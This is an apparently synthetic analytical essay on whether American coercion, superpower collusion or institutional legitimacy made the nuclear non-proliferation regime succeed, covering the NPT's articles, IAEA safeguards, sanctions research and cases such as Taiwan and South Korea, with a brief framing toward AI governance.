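# Whether American leadership or a legitimate international institution made nuclear non-proliferation succeed, and what follows for AI governance

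## The non-proliferation regime and what counts as its success

The nuclear non-proliferation regime is the set of treaties, inspections, export rules and norms that limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Its core is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects nuclear facilities. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than American leaders feared in the early 1960s. Scholars still disagree about what to credit for that, and some now look to the answer for guidance on governing artificial intelligence (AI).

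Accounts of the regime often start with a forecast by President John F. Kennedy, and some misreport it. In *The President's News Conference*, Kennedy (1963) told reporters on 21 March of that year that the world might have ten nuclear powers by 1970 "unless we are successful", up from four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He then imagined a president in the 1970s facing 15, 20 or 25 of them. Kutchesfahani (2018), in *THE NPT AT 50*, has Kennedy predicting 21 additional nuclear countries within a decade, a figure that equals the top of that range minus the four states that already had the bomb. Montilla, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, dates the forecast to 1960. That year may come from a separate remark in *Debate with Richard Nixon in New York and Los Angeles*, where Kennedy (1960) cited "indications" that ten, fifteen or twenty nations would have "a nuclear capacity"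 by the end of 1964.

Kennedy was arguing for arms control both times, and his 1963 figure assumed that talks on banning nuclear tests would fail. A partial test ban followed within months. If "capacity" meant weapons, the 1960 prediction proved wrong more than three years before the NPT, since only China had joined the original four nuclear states by its deadline, the end of 1964. The regime therefore cannot be credited with the whole gap between 25 nuclear states and nine, because part of it comes from comparing a politician's warning with what actually happened.

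A count of what governments did is more useful. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017) lists some 31 countries that have at least explored a nuclear weapons programme since the late 1930s, 17 that launched one, and ten that acquired weapons they could deliver. (Another version of Bleek's summary gives 16 launches, which suggests that it is hard to say exactly what counts as a launch.) About half of the states that explored nuclear weapons therefore went no further, and six or seven started a programme but never acquired a weapon. A larger group, more than 50 by Kutchesfahani's count, could have pursued weapons and decided against it.

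The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *World nuclear forces* (2026) lists nine nuclear-armed states at the start of 2026: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The tenth on Bleek's list is South Africa, which built weapons and then dismantled them. These totals depend on how possession is defined. In Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024), which builds on Bleek's data, a country possesses nuclear weapons once it has an explosive device it can deliver, whether or not it has tested one. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had Soviet weapons on their soil when the Soviet Union broke up, but they are not counted because they never had operational control of them. Counting them would add three cases of states giving up nuclear weapons and make the regime's record look better.

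### What the treaty requires

UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines a nuclear-weapon state, in its most consequential line (Article IX), as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, Russia (as the Soviet Union's successor), the United Kingdom, France and China qualify. Every other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, so India, which first tested a device in 1974, would have to disarm to join. Changing the definition would require an amendment, which any of these five states can veto under Article VIII.

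Under Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state get them. Under Article II, the other parties promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek help in making them. Neither article stops the five from building more of their own.

Article III covers safeguards, which are the accounting, monitoring and inspection the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Non-nuclear-weapon states must accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities, but the five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty. The article also bars all members from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material will be under safeguards.

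In return, the non-nuclear-weapon states get two things. First, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and know-how. This is awkward for a treaty against the bomb, since much of the technology can also be used to make weapons, and a state can get much closer to one without breaking any rule. Second, Article VI commits all parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. Diplomats usually call the whole exchange the grand bargain.

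The disarmament half of the bargain is deliberately weak. According to Kutchesfahani's account of the drafting, India and Sweden wanted to tie non-proliferation to measures such as a freeze on weapons production, and Romania wanted a commitment to specific steps. The United States and the Soviet Union rejected both. Mexico then proposed the duty to negotiate, which has no timetable, verifier or penalty. Many non-nuclear governments saw the imbalance from the start, and in 1968 an Argentine ambassador described the treaty as "the disarmament of the disarmed". World stockpiles peaked at about 64,000 weapons and began to fall only in 1988, eighteen years after the treaty came into force. SIPRI estimates that about 12,187 weapons remained at the start of 2026, but all nine nuclear-armed states are strengthening their arsenals, and new warheads are likely to outpace the dismantling of old ones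 soon.

Article X of the treaty lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and sets no penalty for leaving. Only North Korea has used it. It gave notice in 1993, suspended the notice during talks with the United States, then left in 2003 with one day's warning and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Article X also gave the treaty an initial term of 25 years, which the parties extended indefinitely in 1995. They meet about every five years to review the treaty, and the 2026 conference failed.

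### What the IAEA can and cannot do

The NPT has no secretariat of its own, so the IAEA does the checking. A state declares its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors compare the declaration with accounting records and with what they find on site. For a long time, inspectors mostly checked that declarations were *correct*, meaning that nobody was using declared sites and material for weapons, which left open whether a state had sites or material it had not declared.

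Iraq, an NPT member under safeguards, showed how much could be missed this way. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* recounts that in 1991 the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait found evidence of a covert programme with a complete weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms as enough for a bomb. The agency's board responded by committing it to also check that declarations were complete, with no hidden plants or stocks. In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives the agency more power to look for them. Well over a hundred countries have concluded one, and checks on completeness remain weakest in those that have not. Even after these reforms, the agency largely missed a Syrian facility that Israel bombed in 2007.

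The IAEA cannot punish states that cheat. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Peh and Park, 2026) divides the work of the agency and the treaty into screening (working out which states are likely to cheat, beginning with whether they will join at all), monitoring (gathering data and spotting discrepancies) and verification (cross-checking declarations and investigating whatever looks wrong). The United Nations Security Council or individual governments then decide whether to respond, and can impose sanctions, offer deals or use force. Most of the argument about the regime comes from this division of labour, because observers can credit the same enforcement episode either to the IAEA's findings or to the power of the states that acted on them.

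### Leadership and legitimacy

Strategic leadership is a powerful state's use of its own resources, guarantees and threats to create and maintain a regime that serves its interests. A state powerful enough relative to others to shape international rules is called a hegemon, and in most of this literature the hegemon is the United States. Its tools include aid, trade, diplomatic pressure, sanctions and security guarantees. A security guarantee is a promise to defend another state, which can remove that state's reason to want its own bomb. These tools all change what a government gains or loses by following a rule, so they can work even if the government does not think the rule is a good one.

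Legitimacy is the belief, among those a rule governs, that they ought to obey the rule and the body applying it, regardless of reward or punishment. Historians can in principle look for this belief in cabinet papers and diplomatic cables. Political philosophers also call an institution legitimate when it really is rightful, for example because it was created by fair procedures or treats its members as equals. An institution can be legitimate in one sense but not the other. Someone might judge the NPT unjust because it gives privileges to the five states that tested nuclear weapons before 1967, and still observe that most governments treat it as binding. Someone might also think the IAEA fully deserves trust and find that a particular government does not trust it. Only the belief matters for explaining why states acted as they did. Whether the belief is warranted is a separate question, though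 it matters a great deal to anyone designing a new institution.

Leadership and legitimacy are harder to tell apart in practice than to define. A government that signs under pressure has good reason to cite principle afterwards. Many states called the NPT discriminatory but joined anyway. They might have given in to pressure, thought an unfair rule better than none, or never wanted the bomb and so given up nothing. Power and belief in an institution's legitimacy can also reinforce each other. When North Korea dismissed the IAEA as an American tool, few accepted the charge, which CSIS attributes to the reputation the agency had built by working with so many countries. That reputation was also useful to Washington, and a hegemon would have good reason to protect it. The clearest evidence is whether states keep complying after the reward or threat is removed.

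### Three outcomes that go by the name of success

People who call the regime a success may mean any of three things. The first is *abstention*, where few states have nuclear weapons. The second is *adherence*, where states join and support the regime's agreements. The record on adherence is close to perfect, as more than 190 countries have signed the NPT. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined, and North Korea has left. The third is *compliance*, where members do what they promised. CSIS names five that tried to cheat (Libya, Iran, Syria, North Korea and Iraq) and observes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its safeguards.

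A country can fail one of these three measures without failing the others. India, Israel and Pakistan are failures of abstention and adherence, but not of compliance, because they never joined the treaty. Iraq in the 1980s was a failure of compliance alone, because it had joined and never got the bomb. North Korea counts against all three. A small island state with no reactor and no physicists raises the count of members and of compliant members, but it is not evidence of whether the treaty ever stopped anyone.

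Compliance is also a flawed measure of success because outsiders see only the violations that come to light. Iraq, for example, looked like a member in good standing until 1991. Better inspection can therefore make the record look worse, so Peh and Park propose counting detection as a success in its own right. On their reading, the North Korean case, usually cited as evidence of the treaty's failure, was partly a success up to 2003, since the IAEA exposed the violations and gave other governments grounds to act. That seems a fair judgment of the inspectors, but it is less reassuring about the regime as a whole, given that North Korea has nuclear weapons.

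Much of the scholarly disagreement arises because scholars are explaining different outcomes, some why states joined the regime and others why states did not build the bomb. Rebecca Davis Gibbons, whose book on American leadership Montilla summarises, argues that the United States induced and coerced other countries into adhering to the regime, including countries with neither the interest nor the capacity to build a bomb. Her argument could be correct about why membership is nearly universal and still explain little about why there are nine nuclear-armed states rather than twenty. The theory of superpower collusion addresses that second question more directly. It holds that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to keep other states, including their own allies, from getting the bomb. CSIS objects that the treaty kept gaining important members after the Cold War ended, but this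 is evidence against the theory only to the extent that the theory was meant to explain membership.

Kaplow (2022) examines membership and compliance in separate chapters of a book on the NPT's surprising success. *Membership* argues that states sign when the regime looks effective, because they want assurance that others will keep the same promise. *Compliance* argues that a record of few violations makes further violations less likely, while evidence of widespread cheating makes them more likely. Sceptics can accept that many states joined and complied but deny that membership or compliance did much to prevent proliferation. In their view, states joined because they already had little intention of building weapons. This is a selection effect, which arises when the states that join a treaty are those that would have behaved well without it.

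### The question and the positions on it

Scholars disagree about why few states have nuclear weapons, why nearly every state joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and why most members have complied with it. Some credit American leadership, exercised through guarantees, inducements and threats. Others credit joint leadership by Washington and Moscow, rivals that enforced the regime together and shared an interest in keeping other states from acquiring nuclear weapons. A third group credits the legitimacy of the treaty and its inspectorate, which most states accept. David Backovsky and Joanna Bryson argued in 2023 that the regime needed both leadership and legitimacy, and that AI governance will too, though how much of the nuclear case carries over to AI is an open question. Sceptics think most governments would not have built nuclear weapons anyway, in which case all of these explanations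 would account for less of the regime's apparent success.

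## The case for American power and strategy

The United States opposed the spread of nuclear weapons two decades before there was a treaty against it. In 1946 Congress ended nuclear cooperation with other countries, including Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first bomb. The historian Francis Gavin sees moves like this as parts of one long policy, which he calls inhibition. His *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015) argues that the United States has tried throughout the nuclear age to slow, halt and reverse the spread of the bomb, and to limit the consequences wherever it failed. Gavin adds inhibition to the two aims that most histories use to explain American grand strategy since 1945, containing the Soviet Union and promoting open markets and liberal government.

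### What Washington wanted

The United States opposed nuclear proliferation to protect itself from attack and to preserve its freedom to act abroad. Gavin (2015), in *To Stem the Tide*, treats freedom of action as the main motive. He reasons that deterrence already removes most of the danger of attack, since using a nuclear weapon against the United States would be suicidal for any state. But deterrence also works against the United States, because even a poor country with a handful of warheads, such as North Korea, can make American intervention much riskier. The state with the strongest conventional forces loses most from this, so it has reason to oppose an ally's bomb as well as an enemy's. Gavin quotes a senior official of the George W. Bush administration as saying, "My ideal number of nuclear-weapons states is one."

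The tools in Gavin's account are legal (treaties and norms), coercive (sanctions, export controls and threats of force) and reassuring (alliances and security guarantees). He treats them as one policy because Washington used them together. A security guarantee, for instance, also lets Washington put pressure on an ally by threatening to withdraw it. The tools can also work against each other. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition?*, point out that an alliance that reassures one country may frighten its enemy into wanting a bomb, and that civilian nuclear exports give the exporter leverage but also help the buyer develop skills it could use to build one.

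Gavin argues that inhibition was a policy in its own right because the other two aims fail to explain how Washington behaved. A country interested only in containing the Soviet Union might have welcomed more nuclear-armed allies, as the French general Pierre Gallois recommended. Washington instead pressed West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan to stay non-nuclear and encouraged even Britain to give up its weapons or put them under American control. It also cooperated with Moscow, and once asked the Soviet Union to join it in striking China's nuclear programme. American alliances often grew after the Soviet Union had disappeared. Promoting open economies does not explain these choices either, since Washington also pressed market economies and sometimes did so by withholding trade and technology.

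Inhibition is also hard to reconcile with the leading academic theory of nuclear weapons, which holds that they make their owners cautious and secure. If the weapons had no other effect, their spread would be less alarming. Gavin's later essay *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) faults the theory for failing to predict American non-proliferation policy.

*Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017) collects four scholars' reactions to Gavin's article and related work. Julia Macdonald worries about how much the theory covers. It counts both civilian nuclear cooperation and the stationing of American nuclear weapons on allied soil as inhibition, which makes it hard to name a policy that would not count. A theory this broad needs separate evidence of what officials intended. Macdonald thinks Gavin and others have found enough of it in the archives so far, but she expects finding it to get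 harder as the list of tools grows.

Gavin (2019), in *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age*, argues that research on American pressure has undermined the conventional view of the non-proliferation regime as a grand bargain. Evidence that Washington promoted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for its own purposes weakens that view, but it does not explain why so many other governments joined. Rebecca Davis Gibbons addresses that question.

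### Getting other states to sign

In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), Gibbons argues that how a state came to join the NPT and its later additions depended on how embedded it was in the American-led order, meaning how closely its preferences and values matched Washington's. She distinguishes four kinds of American effort, and Shaw (2022), in *Beyond Nonproliferation Hegemony*, gives examples of each. Low-cost diplomacy might be a message from an embassy, while high-cost diplomacy might be a direct request from one national leader to another. Positive inducements include help with peaceful nuclear technology, and coercion includes threats to withhold aid. A highly embedded state such as Japan should need little more than the embassy's message. States with weaker ties hold out for a leader's attention or something of value. Only coercion is left for hostile states such as Cuba, and it often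 fails.

Gibbons tests this on eleven episodes. They cover how Japan, Indonesia, Egypt and Cuba came to join the NPT, what positions governments took on its extension in 1995, and whether they accepted the Additional Protocol. She weighs American effort against explanations based on security, domestic politics and the fairness of the regime. Craig, Amadae and colleagues (2024) debate the results with her in *Roundtable Review 15-35*. One of them, Tom Sauer, accepts that the United States swayed the other government in seven of the eleven episodes and counts three failures, two of them in Egypt.

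The remaining case is Cuba, which announced in September 2002, after more than three decades of refusal, that it would join the treaty. Four months earlier, the American official John Bolton had accused it of having biological weapons, while Washington was preparing to invade Iraq over similar accusations. Gibbons infers that Cuba joined out of fear. Sauer replies that Cuba had its own reason to join, because it was short of energy and exploring nuclear power. Gibbons points out that Cuba joined several agreements at once, waived an exemption that would have kept inspectors away, and held civil defence drills in the following months. She doubts that any archive will settle the matter, since governments rarely record that they gave in to an enemy. Her reading seems more likely, but it is an inference from timing.

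A more important disagreement is over whether Washington also coerces its friends. Gibbons wrote that coercion is rare, but Nicholas Miller, a political scientist who studies sanctions, found plenty of it in her chapters. The United States and Canada implied that Japan's supplies of nuclear technology would be at risk if it did not ratify the treaty, and Egypt and South Africa received threats too. Gibbons largely conceded the point in her reply. She now thinks that many of the tools are probably coercive, and that Washington keeps the coercion private when the target is a friend. This changes the theory a good deal, because a state's closeness to Washington would then predict how visible the pressure was, and a signature that looked voluntary would be weaker evidence of consent than it seemed.

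Gibbons also found little evidence that the nuclear powers' promises to disarm brought states into the NPT. If states joined because they thought the treaty a fair bargain, as the rival explanation from legitimacy holds, those promises should have attracted members. She still advises the nuclear powers to take disarmament more seriously, because frustration has grown and American leverage has shrunk, though Miller asks why the future should differ from the past. The finding is also limited because, as Michal Onderco notes, her documents come mostly from American archives, which show what Washington asked for more clearly than why foreign governments agreed.

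Sukin (2023), reviewing *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, adds that Israel, a highly embedded state, never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Unlike Israel, most of the states that joined did not want a bomb, so the stronger test of American power is whether it stopped states that might have built one.

### Sanctions and the programmes that never started

Sanctions seem at first to fail that test. Miller counts 22 cases in which the United States imposed sanctions on a nuclear weapons programme already under way, and the sanctions worked in three of them, according to a roundtable on his book *Stopping the Bomb* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019). The failures include South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea.

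Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that if the policy works, we should expect the sanctions actually imposed to have a poor record. A government that depends on the United States for trade, aid or protection, and believes that Washington will really cut these off, has a strong reason not to start a nuclear programme. The governments that go ahead are mostly those with little to lose, or those so determined that they have already accepted the losses, so sanctions against them fail. Matthew Fuhrmann, in the roundtable, compares the mistake of judging sanctions by these cases alone to judging traffic laws by counting speeding tickets and ignoring the drivers who slowed down. This selection effect hides a success, whereas the selection effect in studies of the NPT can make the treaty appear successful.

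Miller can test the argument because it requires both dependence and a credible threat. In the mid-1970s Congress passed laws that committed the United States to punish states taking certain steps towards a bomb. Before then, a dependent ally could reasonably hope to escape punishment. If the argument is right, dependence on the United States should be associated with nuclear restraint mainly after the laws passed. Miller checked this on a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, and also used case studies of South Korea and Taiwan and a new data set of American sanctions.

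Dependent states were less likely to pursue weapons once the threat was credible, and in his doctoral thesis Miller (2014) concluded that this deterrent effect largely accounts for the decline in proliferation over time. Nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since (Brown University, *Nicholas Miller*). The recent ones have all been outside the American sphere of influence.

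Imposed sanctions can still work when a government has underestimated them. South Korea and Taiwan began their programmes before the sanctions laws existed and did not expect punishment. Iran and Iraq may have expected American sanctions but faced broader, multilateral ones. This helps explain why both backed down, Iran at least for a time.

The timing makes this hard to prove. The NPT came into force in 1970, supplier states began to coordinate their nuclear exports in the mid-1970s, and Miller's dividing line is 1976. Fuhrmann suspects that a variable marking the years after 1976 may be capturing effects of the treaty. Adding a variable for the years after 1970 would not help much, because the two periods overlap almost entirely. Miller controls for whether each state had ratified the NPT, and the pattern survives, but the treaty might also have changed how states outside it behaved. His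 best evidence is the link with dependence on Washington. The treaty and the export rules applied to many countries that were not dependent, so they do not obviously explain why dependence made a difference. But Miller allows that dependent states are also more sensitive to norms the United States sponsors, so some of what he measures could be persuasion.

Jayita Sarkar doubts that the threat was as intimidating as the theory requires. In the 1970s Washington needed Western Europe and Japan to help manage America's economic troubles, and supplier governments were keen to keep exporting nuclear technology whatever the Americans wanted. This objection is good for rich suppliers such as France, but weaker for Taiwan and South Korea, which needed American help to defend themselves.

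Miller also concludes that inducements work less well than sanctions, but Andrew Coe's criticism of this conclusion seems right. A reward for stopping and a penalty for continuing change the same calculation, so each should work if it is large enough and the target believes in it. Coe argues that inducements failed with France and Pakistan because both expected the benefits whether or not they stopped. Likewise, a state that expects punishment either way gains nothing by complying. Miller (2019) therefore urges Washington to provide prompt and meaningful sanctions relief once a state has struck a deal.

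If American influence comes from other states' dependence on the United States, it should shrink as they find alternatives. Anderson and colleagues see this happening in the reactor trade. The United States supplied only four of the 33 foreign-built power reactors begun since 2000, while China and Russia supplied 19. In 2014 the United States wanted a binding promise from Vietnam not to enrich uranium, but had to settle for a non-binding statement because Japan and Russia were ready to sell reactors with fewer conditions. So far the loss of influence has affected the terms of deals, while the number of nuclear-armed states has stayed at nine.

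### West Germany, Taiwan and South Korea

According to Gavin, Washington threatened these three allies with pariah status or worse if they went nuclear and rewarded them with protection if they did not. The mix of threats and protection differed from case to case.

West Germany had agreed in the 1950s not to produce nuclear weapons, but a CIA memorandum of May 1957, which Fuhrmann quotes, judged it "almost certain" that West Germany would follow if France began producing weapons on its own. American policy at first made matters worse. After crises in 1956 and 1957 shook NATO, the Eisenhower administration began to share nuclear weapons with its European allies, partly to keep them from building their own. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, another reviewer in Maddux and Macdonald's forum, observes that sharing stimulated European interest in the bomb, and that American control over the weapons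 became dangerously weak in places, as a congressional committee found when it inspected the bases in 1960. Washington later proposed a jointly run nuclear fleet, the Multilateral Force, but dropped the idea.

Gene Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015) argues that West Germany gave way because Washington made its protection conditional. West Germany could not defend itself without American forces, so a threat to withdraw them left it with no better option than to stay non-nuclear. It signed the NPT in 1969 and completed ratification in 1975. The usual explanation, that the American guarantee made a German bomb unnecessary, is incomplete in Gerzhoy's view. A country facing the Soviet army has good reason to doubt that an ally would risk its own cities to defend it, and such doubts are a motive for getting a bomb. Hal Brands, also in the forum, asks how much such guarantees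 worked because of the promise and how much because of the American troops on the ground. Gerzhoy's argument suggests that the troops mattered a great deal, since Washington could visibly take them away. Moscow wanted a non-nuclear Germany at least as much as Washington did, which makes this the hardest of the three cases to credit to the United States alone.

Taiwan began working towards a bomb after China's first nuclear test in 1964. By 1973 it had a Canadian research reactor well suited to making plutonium and was looking for ways to separate it from spent fuel, although it had ratified the NPT in 1970. In 1976 and 1977 Washington demanded that it stop, with American nuclear supplies and the wider relationship at stake, and Taiwan promised to give up separating plutonium. Work resumed in the 1980s, after the United States had recognised the government in Beijing and ended its defence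 treaty with Taipei. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing for the CIA defected, and Washington pressed Taiwan into shutting the reactor down.

Miller argues that Taiwan, a dependent state, underestimated the risk of sanctions and gave in when it discovered its mistake. In the roundtable on Miller's book, Macdonald suggests that Taipei may have believed the threats all along and carried on because it expected the Americans to abandon it whatever it did, or because it thought it could keep the work secret. The revival in the 1980s fits her reading better. It is also the clearest evidence in any of these cases about power and legitimacy, because Taiwan's leaders went back to work on the bomb once the pressure eased, even though its treaty commitment had not changed.

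South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, started a weapons programme in the early 1970s, after Washington had withdrawn a division of about 20,000 troops from the peninsula. His government arranged to buy a plant from France that could separate plutonium. The Ford administration threatened to withhold financing for South Korea's civilian reactors and called the whole security relationship into question. Seoul ratified the NPT in 1975 and abandoned the French plant early in 1976. Sukin thinks the threats to withdraw military support were probably instrumental in the decision to join the treaty. She treats the case as evidence against Gibbons's original theory, in which only hostile states are coerced. It fits the revised version, in which friendly states are threatened in private. The timing also shows that Miller's laws were not essential, since Seoul backed down in response to a threat aimed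 specifically at South Korea, just before Congress made sanctions automatic.

South Korea's interest in a bomb has returned as North Korea's arsenal has grown. In the Washington Declaration of April 2023, the United States promised closer consultation on nuclear matters and more visible deployments around the peninsula, and Seoul reaffirmed that it would stay non-nuclear. Anderson and colleagues say the United States had to "pay more" for the same result.

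Taiwan and South Korea both had real nuclear weapons programmes and stopped them after American threats, which is stronger evidence than any count of treaty signatures. But each faced a hostile neighbour that claimed its territory, and neither could find another protector. Few of the countries that never built a bomb were in that position, so these cases show that American pressure could work, but not how often it was needed.

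### Israel, Pakistan and the charge of inconsistency

Washington did not press all its friends this hard. In 1969, according to the historian Avner Cohen, whose account Sauer relates, President Richard Nixon reached an unwritten understanding with the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir. Israel would not test a weapon and would keep saying that it would not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons to the region. The United States would tolerate Israel's nuclear program and stop pressing it to sign the NPT.

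Pakistan continued its nuclear programme despite American sanctions in the late 1970s. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, Washington needed Pakistan's help. Harold Brown, President Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, said that the United States still objected to the programme but "we will now set that aside for the time being". The Reagan administration then sent military aid.

Sarkar has a longer list of exceptions. The Johnson administration decided in 1966 to do nothing about India's nuclear ambitions, Carter waived restrictions so that India could keep receiving reactor fuel, and Washington said nothing publicly about a suspected South African test in 1979. She asks in what sense the policy was universal if officials enforced it only when nothing else mattered more. *The Reputation for Restraint* (Bélanger, 2018) also finds some leniency toward allies between the 1950s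 and the 1970s, followed by much more extensive efforts.

The fullest defence comes from Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller, in an article on Israel, South Africa and Pakistan that the forum also reviews. They argue that the United States tried to stop all three programmes and, when it failed, fell back on persuading the countries not to test or announce their weapons. An open test could have encouraged neighbours to follow and damaged the credibility of the whole effort. On this view, non-proliferation policy continues after a state gets the bomb. Brands credits American pressure with helping to keep South Africa's weapons hidden until it dismantled them, and thinks it may have prevented an open nuclear rivalry in the Middle East. Macdonald accepts that Washington did more than most people had thought, but suspects it would have done even more if these countries had been less useful to it.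 For example, it might have refused to sell Israel F-4 fighter aircraft unless Israel signed the NPT.

The defence holds as an account of what the United States intended, but it lowers the standard of success. Pakistan built nuclear weapons and tested them in 1998, and Israel has had them for more than half a century. If these cases count as partial successes, the policy aimed only to keep the number of *openly* nuclear states low, which is less than most people credit the regime with.

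The exceptions are weak evidence for American power, because the order of events does not fit well with the claim that the bomb spread where Washington stopped pushing. Most accounts have Israel capable of building a weapon before the 1969 understanding, and Pakistan had defied sanctions before Washington set the matter aside. Miller's theory explains Pakistan better than Israel. He expects sanctions to fail against a determined state that does not depend heavily on the United States, but Israel's ties to Washington were growing closer. He would presumably reply that Israel had its bomb before the threat of sanctions became credible.

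Nuti thinks that Gavin and the article by Rabinowitz and Miller overemphasise continuity in American policy. He writes that when non-proliferation conflicted with Cold War aims, the Cold War aims took priority. Elisabeth Roehrlich, another historian in the forum, adds that the claim of continuity has been politically useful. While promoting the NPT, the Johnson administration claimed in background papers that every administration since the war had opposed the spread of nuclear weapons. It left out Atoms for Peace, the Eisenhower programme that spread civilian nuclear technology around the world. Individual presidents mattered too. Fuhrmann points out that Nixon was lax about proliferation only five years after the Chinese test that had supposedly transformed American policy. Gibbons agrees, and argues that Japan might have joined the NPT sooner if Nixon had shown more interest.

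Nuti also disagrees with Miller about what caused the policy. In the 1950s Washington put its alliances first and shared nuclear weapons with its allies. In the 1960s it made stopping the spread of these weapons the priority and worked with Moscow to do so. Miller attributes the change to China's test in 1964, reinforced by India's in 1974, which convinced officials that each new nuclear state would lead to others. Nuti gives more weight to the growth of Soviet forces. While American territory was safe, giving allies some control over nuclear weapons was a tolerable risk. Once the Soviet Union could strike American cities, Washington needed to prevent any war and tightly control the weapons on its own side. The timing somewhat supports Nuti, since Coe shows that the Kennedy administration was already discouraging allied arsenals in 1961, before China's test.

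Neither Gavin nor Nuti denies that American pressure stopped Taiwan and South Korea from getting the bomb, but they differ on how far anyone can rely on such pressure. In Gavin's account, a dominant state will always want to stop others from getting nuclear weapons, because those weapons limit what it can do. In Nuti's account, the United States put non-proliferation first only after a rival could destroy it, and that rival had its own reasons for wanting to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

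## The case for joint enforcement by the two superpowers

The Soviet Union could have undone much of what American pressure achieved. It had nuclear technology to share and clients who wanted it, and in the 1950s it helped China work towards a bomb. By the late 1960s it was working with Washington to stop other countries from getting one. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), argue that widespread non-proliferation was only possible because of this cooperation. They built a game-theoretic model, which works out each side's best choice given what it expects the other to do, and compared it with the history of the NPT. They call the cooperation collusion because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at the expense of certain other states.

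### Why rivals would enforce a rule together

Both superpowers learned that a nuclear-armed ally is hard to manage. France tested a bomb in 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966. China tested one in 1964, after quarrelling openly with Moscow. An ally with its own bomb needs less protection, so its patron loses influence over it.

But arming an ally also hurts the rival. Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers could have pushed for a treaty in the 1950s but held back because each saw advantages in letting some of its own clients have the bomb. However, the other side can copy this policy, which is called selective proliferation. Kennedy worried that Israel's reactor would lead Egypt to ask Moscow for help with a weapon, and American officials later feared that a South Korean bomb would lead the Soviets or the Chinese to arm North Korea. If both sides arm their allies, neither gains much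 over the other, and both lose influence over the states they armed.

Acting alone would have been even worse, because a superpower that disciplined its own allies while its rival armed others would have carried the whole burden and fallen behind. Moscow would not have helped enforce a rule that let only America's allies have the bomb, so the rule had to cover both sides' allies.

Coe, reviewing Miller's book for Saunders and colleagues, thinks this explains, as Miller cannot, why the United States could not let a few friends go nuclear and stop everyone else. Coe argues that Moscow would have responded in kind. In Miller's account, fear of a chain reaction after China's test turned Washington against all proliferation. But the United States managed to stop most other states even after China, Israel and India had the bomb, which suggests that these chain reactions are modest. Coe's argument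 is good on how proliferation works, but weaker on what officials believed in 1964, when they could not know how few states would follow.

Even two superpowers can coerce only a few countries. In the theory, most states prefer a world with few nuclear powers and will willingly give up the bomb if they expect the superpowers to keep their rivals from getting it, but a few want it regardless. The theory therefore combines two older views of the regime. It is a grand bargain for the willing majority and a cartel for the rest, meaning that a group of nuclear powers imposes a discriminatory rule on them for its own benefit.

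As a hypothetical example, suppose each superpower values a world with few nuclear states at 60 units, and coercing one unwilling state takes 10 units of effort. Stopping eight unwilling states would take 80, more than the goal is worth to either superpower alone. If they split the effort equally, each contributes 40 and comes out 20 ahead. Together they could stop at most 12 states without losing out. Stopping 30 would take 300, or 150 each, and they would give up.

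Now suppose the superpowers ignore the original eight states, and each new bomb frightens three neighbours into wanting one. Stopping those 24 neighbours would take 240, or 120 from each superpower, which is twice what success is worth to either. In this example, coercing a few states early keeps the others willing to go without bombs, so the number to coerce stays small enough for enforcement to be worthwhile.

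Willing compliance in this sense does not require legitimacy. These states comply because it suits them, and many would reconsider if a rival got the bomb. But the regime becomes easier to enforce when more states comply willingly, and a treaty that governments consider fair might increase their number.

### From China's test to the treaty

In the 1950s, Ireland became the first country to call for an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Gibbons (2021) notes that the superpowers took longer to decide that widespread proliferation was too risky. By the early 1960s, the main obstacle to a treaty was the Multilateral Force, a jointly run NATO fleet that the United States had proposed. The Soviet Union would not accept a treaty that allowed West Germany to share control of nuclear weapons.

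China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964, showing that a country with modest industry could build one. American intelligence had judged in 1963 that India probably would not respond to a Chinese test with its own weapons programme, but after the test it put the chances that India would do so at better than even. President Lyndon Johnson asked a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, to review American policy. At its first meeting Gilpatric reported that some officials wondered whether proliferation was inevitable, as Eisenhower had believed. The committee concluded that the United States could stop proliferation, but only with Soviet help.

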